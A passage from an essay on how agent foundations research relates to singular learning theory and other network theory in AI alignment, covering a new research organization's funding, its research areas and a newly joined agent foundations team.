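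Resolution soon announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, initially the only funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. By comparison, Timaeus started in 2023 with $142,000.

The launch post lists five research areas:

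- Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check themselves.
- Learning theory, which includes singular learning theory, other theories of deep learning, and computational mechanics.
- Heuristic arguments, which are attempts to explain what a network knows and estimate the probability of rare behavior.
- Game theory, which includes agent foundations, the design of rules and incentives, and the study of programs that can read each other's code.
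- Personas, or simple patterns in a model's behavior.

So the organization that network theorists helped found did not call their work agent foundations, and it put the older field in a different area. Game theory is an obvious category for FairBot but a strange one for logical induction, which is about a single reasoner's beliefs. The founders still expect some of the deep ideas in agent foundations to be useful on top of existing language models, even though people developed them for distant goals. Each area's director will have substantial freedom over research, hiring and team culture, so an area can join the organization without adopting the other areas' views.

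The agent foundations team came later. Gillen announced it with four other members: Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. The team intends to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team", which had left MIRI two years before. Gillen lists earlier work they want to build on, including logical induction, reflective oracles, tiling agents, corrigibility and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Their first projects include one on understanding concepts, which builds on condensation, one on trust and legitimacy, and one on better foundations for game theory.

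Gillen writes that the team doesn't want its joining to count as "a moral or technical endorsement of all the other work happening at Resolution". The worry Gillen describes is about automation rather than singular learning theory. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, and the team feared that this could lead to work that makes AI more capable in general. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work. The team joined partly to find out whether AI can speed up its own research.

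The larger disagreement is about whether there is enough time for the research. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and hope automation will let them make progress fast enough. The team, which Resolution employs, expects its problem to take longer than that. Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race toward it.

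### Succession

On one reading of this history, agent foundations became the theory of networks. MIRI decided in 2016 to spend half its time on machine learning, and three years later *Risks from Learned Optimization* examined which goals training would produce. Researchers can now watch a simulated mouse switch from seeking a corner to seeking cheese. At each step, researchers replaced a general question about agents with one they could investigate more directly.

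Some theorists of agency wanted this to happen. *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* discusses theorems that would predict what structure a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. It proposes looking for that structure in networks and measuring how sensitive it is to features of the environment, so that experiments can guide the search for theorems. A successor in Lakatos's sense should also account for what its predecessor got right. The belief-state experiments partly do this, because they found an ideal reasoner's beliefs in trained networks.

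Supporters of this reading have to explain why Gillen's team, having seen the newer work, has chosen to continue with the old questions and reading list. Supporters can reply that sciences often drop questions instead of answering them. Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, and later astronomers were right to stop asking. But the question of when an agent should trust its successor still matters. Resolution itself plans to have AI systems do alignment research, so it needs to know when to trust them, and no theory of the loss landscape answers that question.

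### Two sciences with one motive

Singular learning theory and agent foundations could be separate fields with a shared goal, just as virologists and epidemiologists both want to prevent pandemics though neither field is a branch of the other. Singular learning theory began in statistics, and computational mechanics began in physics, so both could exist if nobody had worried about AI. The names, the conference tracks and the different core commitments all support this reading.

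The overlap in people is a minor difficulty for the view that there are two research programs, because one person can help organize both. Gietelink Oldenziel, for example, has written posts announcing Timaeus, the first Iliad conference and the 2025 agent foundations conference.

The overlap in questions is more serious. Gillen counts *Risks from Learned Optimization* as part of the MIRI tradition, and the 2025 agent foundations conference listed inner alignment and learned optimizers among its topics. So people in agent foundations regard the question of what goals training produces as their own, and network theorists are trying to answer it too. Someone who thinks these are separate sciences could say that the question has moved from one to the other, but they would then have to accept that one of the newer program's most important problems came from the older one.

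### One problem in two parts

On the third reading, network theorists study what training produces, and agent foundations researchers study which kinds of agent would be safe to produce and to give power to. Iliad's month-long course, first taught in April 2026, roughly follows this division. Its unit on learning covers singular learning theory and training dynamics. Its unit on agency covers AIXI, Löb's theorem, logical induction and trust in successors. A unit on representations comes between them and teaches computational mechanics alongside natural latents and condensation. The course treats alignment as a single problem, so students need all three units.

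Resolution's founders started it with a similar hope, that partial success in one area can fill a gap left by partial success in another. They say singular learning theory might identify the "knobs" of training, meaning when to intervene and on what, but not how to set them. Somebody has to choose the settings because, for example, the theory of training doesn't determine whether an agent that meets its own copies should learn to cooperate.

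However, the founders expect scalable oversight to supply the settings and don't mention agent foundations in this example. The division of labor also works only if trained networks become agents that the older theory describes, and the dispute over coherence theorems leaves that open. Above all, nobody has yet produced an important alignment result by using one program's theorem in the other's experiment, or the reverse. The closest attempts use ideal predictors, which model beliefs but not goals. So the third reading describes a plan better than it describes the research so far, which fits two sciences that share a motive and one question.

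Gillen's team could change this with its project on concepts. If its theory predicts which concepts an agent should form in a given environment, researchers at Timaeus or Simplex could train networks in that environment and identify the concepts they form, without being told the predictions. A match would be the first good evidence that the two groups are working on parts of one problem.
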